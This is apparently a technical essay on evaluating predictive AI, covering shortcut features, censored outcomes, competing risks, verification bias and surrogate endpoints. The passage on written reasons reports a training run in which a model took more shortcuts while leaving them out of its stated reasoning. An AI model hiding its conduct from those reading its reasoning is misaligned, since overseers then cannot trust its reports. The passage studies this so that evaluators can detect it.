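An evaluation free of leakage can still mislead, because the system may predict the outcome from something other than what its developers claim. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, looked at which of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals were still alive about three years later. Of those with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% had survived. Of those tested at 4 pm, 93.0% had survived with an abnormally low count and 91.4% with an abnormally high one. Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried about a patient, so the hour reflects their concern. For 118 of the 174 kinds of laboratory test that helped to predict survival, the timing was a better predictor than the result.

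The hour of the blood test is a shortcut feature if the system is supposed to judge the patient's blood. It isn't leakage, because it is in the record on the index date and would predict real deaths years later in actual use too. The predictions will fail if the hospital starts testing everyone at 4 am. While the routine stays the same, they may remain accurate, but doctors would learn from them only that they had been worried about the patient. Testing the system on more patients from the same hospital would reveal neither problem.

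### Predict from the suspect features alone

Evaluators can first list features that might serve as proxies for the outcome, such as the hospital, the scanner, the sponsor of a drug trial or the wording of a question. They then train a simple model on those features alone. If it scores nearly as well as the AI, the AI may add little predictive value beyond those features.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. The network detected existing pneumonia, but the same checks work for predictions of later outcomes. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of the NIH's. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, compared with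 0.931 for the network. A second network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images.

Within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help prediction, the pneumonia network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Calculating the AUC separately for each site is easy and can expose this kind of shortcut without data from a third hospital.

The wording of a question can be a shortcut in forecasting. Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on questions that another team had generated from news articles, and gave it no news to read. It answered over 80% of later yes-or-no questions correctly (guessing would get 50%) and up to 80% of those with four options (guessing would get 25%). DeBERTa was too old to know about the events, so it must have picked up patterns in the wording. Since the question writer knew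 the outcomes, this shortcut is also a form of leakage. The same method got 55% on questions from Metaculus and 59% on questions from Manifold. A forecaster tested on the yes-or-no news questions therefore has to beat 80%, rather than 50%, to show any skill.

A high score from this check shows that a shortcut is available, but not that the AI uses it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* makes this distinction for foundation models, large models trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tested 11 such models on images of blood cells. Using any model's features, a simple classifier could identify an image's scanner with at least 99% accuracy. But the classifier's accuracy had almost no relation to how much accuracy the models lost on other datasets.

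The check also misses any feature that nobody lists. Zech and colleagues learned only afterwards that Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency images were stored with inverted colours. Removing an obvious clue, such as the metal markers that the hospitals' technicians placed on patients, may not help either. The markers made the hospital easy to identify, but nearly three quarters of the regions in a sample of NIH images were each enough to identify it.

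### Match cases and controls

Matching tests whether the AI relies on the suspect features. For each case, evaluators choose a control with similar values of those features, so the features no longer predict the outcome. An AI that relied on them will do worse on the matched cases and controls.

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a model on hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3% of which came from patients with fractures. Its AUC was 0.78. A model that used only hospital variables, such as the scanner and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority, reached 0.89, and adding the X-ray did not improve that score. The researchers then tested the image model on 207 X-rays with fractures and about the same number without, which they selected in four different ways.

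| How the researchers chose the controls | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched on the scanner, order priority and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

Matching on age and sex alone would not have revealed the problem. The last figure has a confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the model was no better than chance once these variables could no longer help it.

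AI may still be able to detect hip fractures despite this result, because the model tested was weak. It shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, summarized it in ten numbers, and had only 572 fracture images to learn from. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on another team's model, built in Australia, which first zoomed in on the hip joint. That model's AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching, although they had fewer variables to match on.

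Matching can only control for recorded features. It can also make the task legitimately harder. Patients who were rushed to X-ray after a fall but have no fracture may have a damaged hip that is harder to tell from a broken one. Part of a drop in AUC after matching may come from these difficult controls.

If evaluators can vary the suspect feature directly, they don't need to match cases. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) used images of the same tissue specimens from several scanners, so differences between the images of one specimen came from the scanning. The paper also describes a training method that makes predictions more consistent across scanners. According to *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), the method cut one measure of variation from 0.389 to 0.121 in a model that predicts the status of EGFR, a cancer gene. The AUC rose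 from 0.738 to 0.768, so the model did not need scanner information to be accurate.

### When a shortcut resembles the disease

It can be hard to tell whether a feature is a shortcut. Glaucoma becomes more common with age, and both glaucoma and ageing change the optic disc at the back of the eye. If a glaucoma model gets worse when researchers remove information about age from its features, it may have been treating old eyes as diseased, or the removal may also have taken away real signs of glaucoma.

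Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, tries to separate these explanations by repeating the removal on pairs of diseased and healthy patients of the same sex and similar age. Age and sex cannot predict the disease within these pairs, so removing them should cost nothing if they were only shortcuts. Sharma tested six foundation models on eye photographs and chest X-rays. Removing age and sex lowered the AUC in all 12 combinations of model and task, by up to 0.09. After matching, no loss was larger than 0.005, the smallest that Sharma considers detectable. (One eye dataset had only 79 pairs, so Sharma matched them on age alone.)

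These results are good evidence that the models used age and sex as shortcuts, but weaker evidence that they used no real signs of disease. Sharma checked the method by adding to one eye model's features a disease signal that overlapped with age. The loss before matching rose from 0.022 to 0.081, but the loss in the matched test was only 0.004. The matched test could therefore miss a fairly large overlap.

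Sharma also found that further training on a small glaucoma dataset nearly doubled the link between one model's glaucoma score and age in healthy eyes. The model's AUC did not change, so an evaluator who checked only the AUC would have missed this.

### Test at new sites

Testing a model at a new hospital changes many features at once, including ones nobody thought to list. The pneumonia network's AUC fell from 0.931 on the two hospitals it was trained on to 0.815 in Indiana. To test whether differences in pneumonia rates between hospitals could cause such a drop, Zech and colleagues built several sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the original hospitals. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals.

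| Pneumonia rate in the training data | AUC on new patients from the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at the NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

With a stronger shortcut, the network scored higher on data from its training sources but lower on data from elsewhere. However, the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there had pneumonia, and a test of that size could miss a weaker shortcut.

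Long-range predictions are harder to test at new sites, because few places have followed patients for years. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* (Gillani, von Eisenhart‐Rothe and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of predictions up to nine years ahead. All but one trained models on the same dataset, and only 27% tested them on outside data. The median AUC was 0.81 on the original data and 0.75 on outside data.

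A drop in performance at a new site can have other causes, such as different patients or a different way of recording the outcome. A shortcut that exists at every site will cause no drop. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network could find collapsed lungs at any hospital by detecting the tubes, but miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

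### Use outcomes that the claimed mechanism could not affect

Evaluators can also check whether the same predictions track a negative control, which is epidemiologists' term for an outcome unrelated to what the system is said to detect. If REDMOD's score reflects early changes in the pancreas, it should not predict who will break a wrist. If it did, the score might reflect general frailty, or which scanners a hospital uses for its sicker patients. For the system that predicts failures of cancer-drug trials, late posting of results by the sponsor could serve as a negative control if the company claims that the system judges biology.

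A good negative control is an outcome that the suspected shortcut would predict but the claimed mechanism would not, and it can be hard to find. Pancreatic cancer can cause weight loss and weakness, which could lead to falls, so REDMOD might predict some wrist fractures without relying on a shortcut. If its score does not predict the fractures, that rules out only shortcuts that would have predicted them.

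A model may be able to predict the main outcome by using a shortcut. In Gillani and colleagues' review, models that predicted knee replacement surgery had a median AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for models that predicted damage to the joint. Whether people have surgery depends partly on their access to care, so a model can do well partly by identifying who has better access. The two medians come from different studies, so the gap between them does not measure how much this shortcut helped.

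Evaluators can remove the relevant part of an image and check whether the model still predicts accurately. *Mask of truth* (2024) tested several kinds of medical image this way and found that neural networks could rely on irrelevant regions. The AUC after masking gave strong evidence of a shortcut for chest X-rays but no sign of one for glaucoma, though the researchers warn that shortcuts can be harder to detect in glaucoma images.

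### Measure the gain over what people already knew

Some shortcuts work everywhere because they reflect what experts already suspect. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested for such a shortcut in a widely used model from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. For comparison, they also built a simple model that used no information about doctors' orders.

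| Predictions included | AUC of Epic's model | AUC of the comparator |
|---|---|---|
| All predictions until discharge | 0.87 | Not reported |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Also before any order suggesting that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The first row includes predictions made after sepsis had begun, so it has the leakage problem described in the previous section. The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 has a different cause. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the definition of sepsis. Before those orders, Epic's model was no better than chance, so it gave doctors no useful early warning.

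Part of that fall occurs because less information is available earlier in a stay. The comparator, which could not copy doctors, lost 0.09 and Epic's model lost 0.15, so a rough estimate is that 0.06 came from the Epic model's reliance on doctors' actions. The scoring method may also have lowered the figure in the last row. Kamran and colleagues used the highest risk score from each stay, and patients without sepsis often had days to reach a high score, while those with sepsis might have had only hours.

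Epic has since updated the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (February 2026) reports AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 at four sites, and 0.80 to 0.90 before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Median warning times ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those signs. This is much better evidence of a useful warning than there was for the old model. But Tuttle, Maas and colleagues found in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) that the updated model's AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score and 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately.

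The result also depends on which order is taken as the sign that clinicians suspect sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found little or no loss of accuracy before orders for blood cultures and antibiotics, but under one definition of sepsis, the AUC fell to 0.75 before the first lactate test.

An AI can also be accurate without improving on a simpler method. *A clinical decision support tool for accurate hip fracture prediction* used national records of 3.5 million Swedish adults to predict who would break a hip. A deep-learning model with 2,500 variables had an AUC of 0.89 at one year. A version with 35 variables reached 0.88, and Cox models, a standard statistical method, did about as well.

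### Check whether a forecaster is copying the crowd

Copying a market price that was public on the index date adds nothing to what people already knew, though it is not leakage. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving the AI the price and measuring how much its prediction improves on that price.

Another check is to average the AI's forecast with the crowd's and see whether the result beats the crowd alone. For Brier scores, the following always holds:

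score of the averaged forecast = average of the two scores − ¼ × mean squared gap between the two forecasts

If the AI and the crowd both score 0.150 and their forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points, the average of their forecasts scores 0.150 − 0.01 ÷ 4 = 0.1475. The AI therefore adds information even though it does not beat the crowd. An AI that copied the crowd exactly would leave the score at 0.150. One that copied the crowd and added random errors of about 10 points would score 0.160, and averaging its forecasts with the crowd's would give 0.1525, which is worse than the crowd alone.

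The gain of 0.0025 is so small that detecting it could take about 3,100 independent claims, by the sample-size formula given earlier. The check also cannot show where the extra information came from. A leaked answer or a local shortcut would improve the average too, so evaluators still need the other tests. The crowd's forecast has to date from the same moment as the AI's, since a later forecaster may have read more recent news.

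### Why written reasons are weak evidence

Evaluators still need these tests when a language model explains its forecast, because the explanation is more text from the same model and may not mention what influenced the forecast. A model could base its prediction that a drug trial will fail on the sponsor's small size, then write a plausible paragraph about tumour biology.

Training can widen the gap between the reasons a model gives and its behaviour. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Although these were shortcuts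 in carrying out tasks rather than shortcut features, a developer could cause the same problem by rewarding a forecasting model for reasons that sound scientific.

Evaluators can test for shortcuts better by changing the input and checking whether the forecast changes than by reading the model's reasoning. A shortcut mentioned in the reasoning is a useful lead, but the lack of a mention is not evidence that the model used none. For example, evaluators could remove the sponsor's name from each drug trial's entry and run the model again. If the forecasts change by 20 points and the explanations never mentioned the sponsor, the explanations were incomplete. If the forecasts do not change, the model may still have inferred the sponsor from the drug's name or the list of hospitals, so evaluators should remove those details too.

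## Scoring when only some of the outcomes are known

The scoring methods described so far require evaluators to know every outcome. In a long test, people usually want results earlier, while some claims are still open. Scoring only the resolved claims is misleading even when the forecaster is perfect, because a claim resolves as soon as the event happens, but evaluators must wait until the deadline to confirm that it didn't happen.

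Suppose an AI has made 1,000 claims that a patient will have a certain disease within five years. Each patient's true chance is 20%, made up of 8% in the first two years and 12% in the next three. The AI says 20% every time, so it is perfectly calibrated. It made 600 of the claims five years ago and 400 two years ago. If the disease occurs exactly as often as expected, evaluators will see this:

| Claims | Events in years 1–2 | Events in years 3–5 | No event in five years | Still open |
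|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 made five years ago | 48 | 72 | 480 | 0 |
| 400 made two years ago | 32 | Not yet known | Not yet known | 368 |

Of the 632 resolved claims, 152 (24%) ended in an event, but only 48 of the 368 open claims (13%) will. Leaving out the open claims therefore removes mostly non-events, which makes the AI's probabilities seem too low. A backtest that includes questions because they have resolved has the same bias.

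Statisticians call the 368 open claims censored, meaning that follow-up ends before the outcome is known. Evaluators still know that no event happened in the first two years for any of these claims.

### Weighting by the chance of still being followed

The usual remedy is to weight each resolved claim so that it also represents similar claims that evaluators could not follow for as long. Evaluators could see events in the first two years for all 1,000 claims, so each of those events gets a weight of 1. They could see events in year four only for the 600 older claims, which are 60% of the total, so each of those events gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67. Claims that reached five years without an event also get a weight of 1.67.

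| Claims | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in years 1–2 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| Events in years 3–5 | 72 | 1/0.6 | 120 |
| No event in five years | 480 | 1/0.6 | 800 |
| Still open | 368 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted numbers add up to 1,000 claims with 200 events, which recovers the true rate of 20%. This method is called inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting. *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* (Prince, Bommert and colleagues, 2025) describes it as building an artificial population in which nobody's follow-up ended early.

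The same weights correct the Brier score. For *n* claims with a horizon of *t*, the weighted version is:

weighted Brier score = (1 ÷ *n*) × sum of *w*(*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability and *y* is the outcome, 1 or 0. Let *G*(*s*) be the chance that follow-up of a claim lasts at least until time *s*. The weight *w* is then:

- 1 ÷ *G*(*T*) if the event happened at time *T*, before the horizon
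- 1 ÷ *G*(*t*) if the claim reached the horizon without an event
- 0 if follow-up ended before either

The weighting works because every claim counts once on average. A claim with a 60% chance of complete follow-up counts 1.67 times if evaluators can follow it to the end and zero times if they can't, so its average count is 0.6 × 1.67 ≈ 1. *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (Kvamme and Borgan, 2019) gives the full proof that the expected score equals the score evaluators would get if they knew every outcome.

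In the example, the AI's weighted score is 0.160, the same as it would be with complete data. On the resolved claims alone, the AI scores 0.184, slightly worse than the 0.183 of a forecaster who wrongly says 24% every time.

When people drop out at different times, evaluators have to estimate *G*. The most common method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, multiplies together the shares of people who stay from one period to the next. If 10% of those remaining leave each year, then 0.9⁵ = 59% are left after five years, and each gets a weight of about 1.7. Prince and colleagues found in simulations that it generally made little difference whether they estimated *G* from the training data or the test data, though they lean towards the test data when the sample is small or noisy, or when dropout depends on people's characteristics.

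Weights can become very large. If only 2% of people remain at the horizon, each one counts as 50, and a few outcomes can determine the score. Evaluators can cap the weights, which makes the score more stable but slightly biased. Weighting cannot help if no claim has reached the horizon. The drug-trial test described earlier has a single index date in 2027, so in 2029 evaluators could score two-year forecasts but not six-year ones.

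### Forecasts that depend on the age of the claim

The weighted score can still be very misleading if a forecaster's probabilities depend on when it made the claim. For example, a forecaster might assign 20% to the 600 older claims and 100% to the 400 newer ones. The only newer claims with known outcomes are the 32 that ended in an event, so the forecaster appears to be right about every newer claim that can be scored.

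| Forecaster | Resolved claims only | Weighted score | Only the 600 older claims | Score once every outcome is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 20% for every claim | 0.184 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Says 24% for every claim | 0.183 | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| Says 20% for older claims, 100% for newer ones | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.160 | 0.416 |

The forecaster with the best weighted score will turn out to be by far the worst. This can happen without anyone cheating. If developers train a model only on resolved cases, every recent case in its training data ended in an event, so a model that can identify recent cases will learn to predict events for them.

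Kvamme and Borgan found signs of this in data from KKBox, a music-streaming service. They trained one neural network after removing customers whose outcome was still unknown, and another with a method that allows for censoring. The first network should have been worse, because removing those customers makes leaving look more common than it is, but it had the better weighted score for longer subscriptions. In a simulation, a model that could infer the cut-off date scored better than the true probabilities.

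Basing the weights on each claim's date does not solve the problem. Evaluators would calculate the chance of complete follow-up as 100% for older claims and 0% for newer ones, so every resolved claim would get a weight of 1. This is the same as scoring only the resolved claims.

Kvamme and Borgan propose scoring only the claims whose full horizon has passed, which here means the 600. Evaluators select them by date, regardless of outcome, so non-events are not underrepresented. This discards the 32 early events among the newer claims, and evaluators can't identify the bad forecasts for those claims until the claims are five years old, but it doesn't give those forecasts good scores either. It is usually the better choice for AI claims with recorded dates. If some patients among the 600 have also dropped out, evaluators can apply weights within that group.

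### When follow-up ends for a reason

Weighting assumes that the people who remain in a study are like the people who left. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (Lillelund, Qi and Greiner, 2025) gives an example where this may not hold. Patients with a high-grade tumour, whose cancer cells look more abnormal, may be more likely both to relapse and to drop out of a study.

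For example, if 30% of 500 patients with high-grade tumours and 10% of 500 with low-grade tumours will relapse, the overall rate is 20%. If 60% of the high-grade patients and 20% of the low-grade patients leave at the start, the 600 who remain have 60 + 40 = 100 relapses, or 17%. Giving each remaining patient the same weight of 1/0.6 leaves the rate at 17%, so a forecaster with perfect probabilities appears to exaggerate the risk.

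If researchers recorded the grade, they can estimate *G* separately for each group. The 60 high-grade relapses then count as 60 ÷ 0.4 = 150 and the 40 low-grade ones as 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50, which again gives 200 in 1,000. If nobody recorded the grade, researchers can't calculate these weights or detect the error from the remaining data.

How a study defines the end of follow-up can create the same problem. *Explainable Machine Learning for Head and Neck Cancer Risk Stratification* (Ghanem, Bata and colleagues, 2026) used hospital records of 157,031 patients in Debrecen, Hungary, 486 of whom later had head and neck cancer. For everyone else, follow-up ended at the last recorded visit. But a patient who stays healthy may have no reason to come back, while one who develops cancer probably will. Follow-up therefore ends early partly because the patient did not get cancer, which can make the estimated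 risk too high. Using the database's end date for everyone would avoid this, but it would count patients as healthy even if they had died, moved away or been diagnosed elsewhere.

Follow-up on AI claims often depends on people with an interest in the result. A sponsor may stop updating the registry entry of a trial that is going badly, and a start-up in trouble may stop publishing its revenue. Treating these outcomes as missing at random would make failure look rarer than it is.

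In *Position* (2025), Lillelund, Qi and colleagues simulated what happens as the link between dropout and risk gets stronger. A standard model's true error, averaged over time, rose from 0.090 to 0.245, because dropout distorted its training data too. The usual scores became less accurate, and could even improve as the model got worse.

The score that Lillelund, Qi and Greiner propose allows for such a link by filling in the missing event times with estimates that assume a particular connection between dropout and risk. On 12 datasets with real inputs and simulated outcomes, its error was on average 12–16% smaller than the weighted score's. This gain is modest, and evaluators have to assume the form and strength of the connection because they can't determine either from the data. They can at least repeat the calculation with several assumed strengths to see whether the conclusion changes.

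A cruder check, which needs no such assumption, is to calculate the lowest and highest possible rates. In the tumour example, 100 of the 600 remaining patients relapsed and 400 are missing. The overall relapse rate would be 10% if none of the missing patients relapsed and 50% if all of them did. That range is too wide to be useful here, but with 20 missing patients instead of 400 it would be narrow enough for most purposes. Spending money on tracing people who drop out is therefore often more useful than a better formula.

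### Measuring accuracy at a particular time

The AUC also needs adapting when outcomes arrive over time. The time-dependent AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who has the event before time *t* received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person who does not have it by then. Evaluators usually set *t* to the horizon, and they can use the same weights as before to account for censoring.

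Without weights, early events have too much influence. In the opening example, 80 of the 152 known events (53%) came in the first two years. Complete data would include 200 events, and those 80 would make up only 40% of them. Early events are often easier to predict. The ovarian cancer marker CA125 had AUCs of 0.84 and 0.72 in its two periods. If the AI had the same AUCs for events in the first two years and for later ones, the resolved claims would give an AUC of 0.78 instead of the correct 0.77. The gap would be larger if more of the claims were recent.

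Many studies report the concordance index, or C-index, which measures how often, in a pair of people, the one who has the event first also had the higher predicted risk. This is reasonable if the goal is to predict who will have the event sooner. It is the wrong measure for a claim about what will happen within five years, because the score also depends on whether the model ranks someone who has the event in year one above someone who has it in year four, and both events fall within the five years.

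*The c-index is not proper for the evaluation of t-year predicted risks* (Blanche, Kattan and Gerds, 2019) gives an example in which a wrong model gets a higher C-index than the true risks. Everyone has the same 63% chance of the event within the horizon, but a marker is related to when the event happens. A model that gives people different risks based on the marker has a C-index of 0.619, while the true risks get 0.5. The time-dependent AUC is 0.5 for both, which is correct because nothing can separate the people who will have the event by the horizon from those who won't. The two measures can also differ a lot on real data. In one of the paper's five datasets, the same model had an AUC of 0.89 at five years and a C-index of 0.77.

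Like the AUC, the C-index depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't measure calibration. In *The C-index illusion*, da Silva and Alvares (2026) rebuilt a published model that predicts hard-drive failures. Its C-index was 0.96, but it predicted that 12.4% of drives would fail within three years, and 14.6% actually failed. This was on the data used to fit the model, where calibration should have been at its best.

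*The C-index Multiverse* (2025) describes several versions of the index, including a recent one that does favour the true model under certain conditions. But for a claim with a fixed horizon, the time-dependent AUC and the Brier score are simpler and measure what the claim is about. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues reviewed 92 papers from 2023 to 2025 and judged that about 72% used measures that did not fit their stated aims, often without explaining what they assumed about censoring.

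### Competing events

A person who dies of a heart attack can no longer be diagnosed with cancer. Death is then a competing event, one that makes the predicted event impossible. It differs from censoring because the outcome is known. If the claim was that the patient would be diagnosed with cancer within five years, it was false, and evaluators should score it as 0.

Treating the death as censoring would give extra weight to people who are still alive, as if the dead patient could have had cancer later. This makes the event look more common than it is. *Validation of prediction models in the presence of competing risks* (van Geloven, Giardiello and colleagues, 2022) describes an internationally recommended model of kidney failure that overestimated the five-year risk in patients with advanced kidney disease by 10 percentage points on average and by 37 points in the highest-risk group. These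 errors could have led doctors to treat patients unnecessarily. Earlier evaluations had missed the problem because they also ignored deaths.

The effect depends on how common the competing event is. In van Geloven and colleagues' example, 103 of 1,000 older patients had a recurrence of breast cancer within five years, while 187 died without one. The problem also arises outside medicine, since a borrower who repays a loan early can no longer default. Da Silva and Alvares estimated that 20.0% of loans from the lending platform Bondora defaulted within a year. Treating early repayment as censoring raised the estimate to 22.2%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for the safest loans and 3.9 for the riskiest.

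For the drug-trial claims, the competing event is a sponsor cancelling a trial for business reasons before the drug could fail. Imagine that sponsors cancel 40 of 100 trials this way, and the drug fails in 30 of the other 60. There are two possible failure rates, and they answer different questions:

- **30%** is the chance that a trial will run and show that the drug does not work. Evaluators can check this claim, with the cancelled trials scored as 0.
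- **50%** is the chance that a drug would fail if its trial ran to the end. This is closer to a claim about biology, but it holds for all 100 drugs only if the cancelled ones would have failed as often as the rest. Sponsors may cancel the trials they have least faith in, and nobody will see what those trials would have shown.

The protocol has to specify which of these definitions the claim uses. The drug-trial protocol described earlier used a third, counting every cancellation as a failure, which would give 70%.

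For the time-dependent AUC, van Geloven and colleagues count people who had the competing event as not having had the predicted event. A model that estimates a high cancer risk for someone who then dies of a heart attack therefore scores lower, even if the estimate was sound.

### Outcomes that someone has to check

Some outcomes stay unknown until somebody looks for them. An aneurysm in the abdomen, a bulge in the body's main artery, often causes no symptoms until it bursts, but an ultrasound scan can find it. Suppose an AI predicts that 500 of 10,000 patients will have one in five years' time. Five years later, a hospital scans all 500 and a random 5% of the other 9,500.

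| | Patients | Scanned | Aneurysms found | Estimated aneurysms in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 475 | 5 | 100 |

Among the patients with a scan, the AI flagged 100 of the 105 with an aneurysm, a sensitivity of 95%. But each unflagged patient with a scan represents 20 unflagged patients, so the 5 missed aneurysms represent about 100. The AI therefore found 100 of roughly 200 aneurysms, a sensitivity of about 50%. This error, called verification bias, also makes specificity look too low. Among the scanned patients, the AI cleared 470 of the 870 without an aneurysm, or 54%, while the corrected figure is 9,400 of 9,800, or 96%.

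The biostatistician Colin Begg and the physician Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It starts from the share of true cases among flagged and unflagged people, which selective checking does not distort, and combines these shares with the size of each group:

sensitivity = (flagged share × rate among flagged) ÷ [(flagged share × rate among flagged) + (unflagged share × rate among unflagged)]

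Here that is (0.05 × 0.20) ÷ [(0.05 × 0.20) + (0.95 × 0.0105)] = 50%. Weighting each scanned patient by one divided by their chance of being scanned gives the same result, so this is the earlier weighting method applied to checks instead of follow-up.

The correction assumes that among patients with the same AI result, those who get a scan are no more or less likely to have an aneurysm than those who don't. This is a safe assumption when patients are scanned at random, but it may not be when doctors choose whom to scan. If doctors had scanned the 475 unflagged patients who worried them most, the rate among the other 9,025 might be only 0.2%, or about 18 aneurysms. The AI would then have found 100 of 123 aneurysms, or 81%, and the correction would greatly underestimate that share. If the doctors had chosen patients only by age and smoking, evaluators could apply the correction separately within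 each combination of the two, but they cannot correct for reasons that nobody recorded.

If nobody checks any unflagged patients, the AI's measured sensitivity is 100% no matter how many cases it missed. Even a random sample can leave a lot of uncertainty. With only 5 aneurysms found, the 95% confidence interval for the AI's sensitivity runs from about 30% to 76%. Scanning 20% of the unflagged patients would narrow it to roughly 39% to 62%, but require 1,425 more scans. Evaluators can get more precision from the same number of scans by scanning a larger share of the patients just below the threshold, where missed cases are most likely, and a smaller share of the rest. They then have to record each patient's chance of selection and weight the results by its inverse.

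### Bail, loans and research grants

Sometimes a decision prevents the outcome from being observed, which is called the selective-labels problem. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail before trial never learns whether that person would have come back to court, and a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Checking later doesn't help, because these outcomes never occurred.

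The people who made the decisions usually knew more than the data contain. Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical records, and judges release the 500 who seem reliable in court. Of those released, 10% miss their trial, but 40% of the other 500 would have missed theirs if released. An AI that predicts 10% for everyone looks perfectly calibrated on the released defendants, but the true average for all 1,000 is 25%. Weighting the released defendants cannot correct this, because nothing in the records distinguishes them from the defendants who were jailed.

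A bank can solve the problem by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject and accepting the losses. A court can't release people at random, but it can sometimes learn from differences between judges. If it assigns cases at random and one judge releases 90% of defendants while another releases 70%, the lenient judge's cases include outcomes for many people whom the strict judge would have jailed. This comparison still doesn't show what the 10% whom the lenient judge jails would have done if released.

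A funder that uses an AI to choose research ideas has the same problem. If it funds only the ideas the AI rates highly, it will find out how often those succeed but not how many good ideas the AI rejected. It could set aside part of its budget to fund a random sample of the rejected ideas, but it has to do so from the start, because ten years later it will be too late.

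## Using early outcomes in place of late ones

The weighting methods in the previous section work only if some claims have reached their horizon. Before then, evaluators can use a surrogate outcome, an earlier measurement that stands in for the late one. A cancer trial might count how many tumours shrink instead of waiting to see how long patients live. A test of an AI that picks promising research ideas might count citations in the first two years.

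Surrogates can make tests smaller as well as shorter, because the early event is usually more common. In the simulated screening trials in *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, counting advanced cancers gave an average 76% chance of detecting a real benefit, while counting deaths gave 37%. The extra precision is useful only if the effect on the surrogate is in the same direction as the effect on the late outcome.

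### Drugs that improved the surrogate and raised deaths

People who often have premature heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so drugs that suppress these beats seemed likely to save lives. According to *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, this reasoning led to the approval of one such drug.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the idea. Researchers recruited 2,309 heart attack survivors and looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's premature beats. They found a drug that did this for 1,727 of the patients, and randomly assigned each of them to receive either their drug or a placebo. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already shown the desired change in the surrogate.

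The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covers two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients taking them had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. In the final analysis, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, and nobody knew why. Non-fatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were equally common in both groups, so tracking those as well would have given no warning.

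### Prentice's criterion

A few months before the CAST results, Prentice had proposed a strict criterion for surrogates in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). Patients with the same surrogate history must have the same rate of the late outcome whichever treatment they received, and the surrogate must help predict that outcome. If both conditions hold, a treatment can change the late outcome only by changing the surrogate.

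The invented figures below show how a surrogate can predict deaths and still mislead.

| | Placebo: patients | Placebo: deaths | Drug: patients | Drug: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few premature beats | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 48 (6%) |
| Many premature beats | 800 | 40 (5%) | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 44 (4.4%) | 1,000 | 68 (6.8%) |

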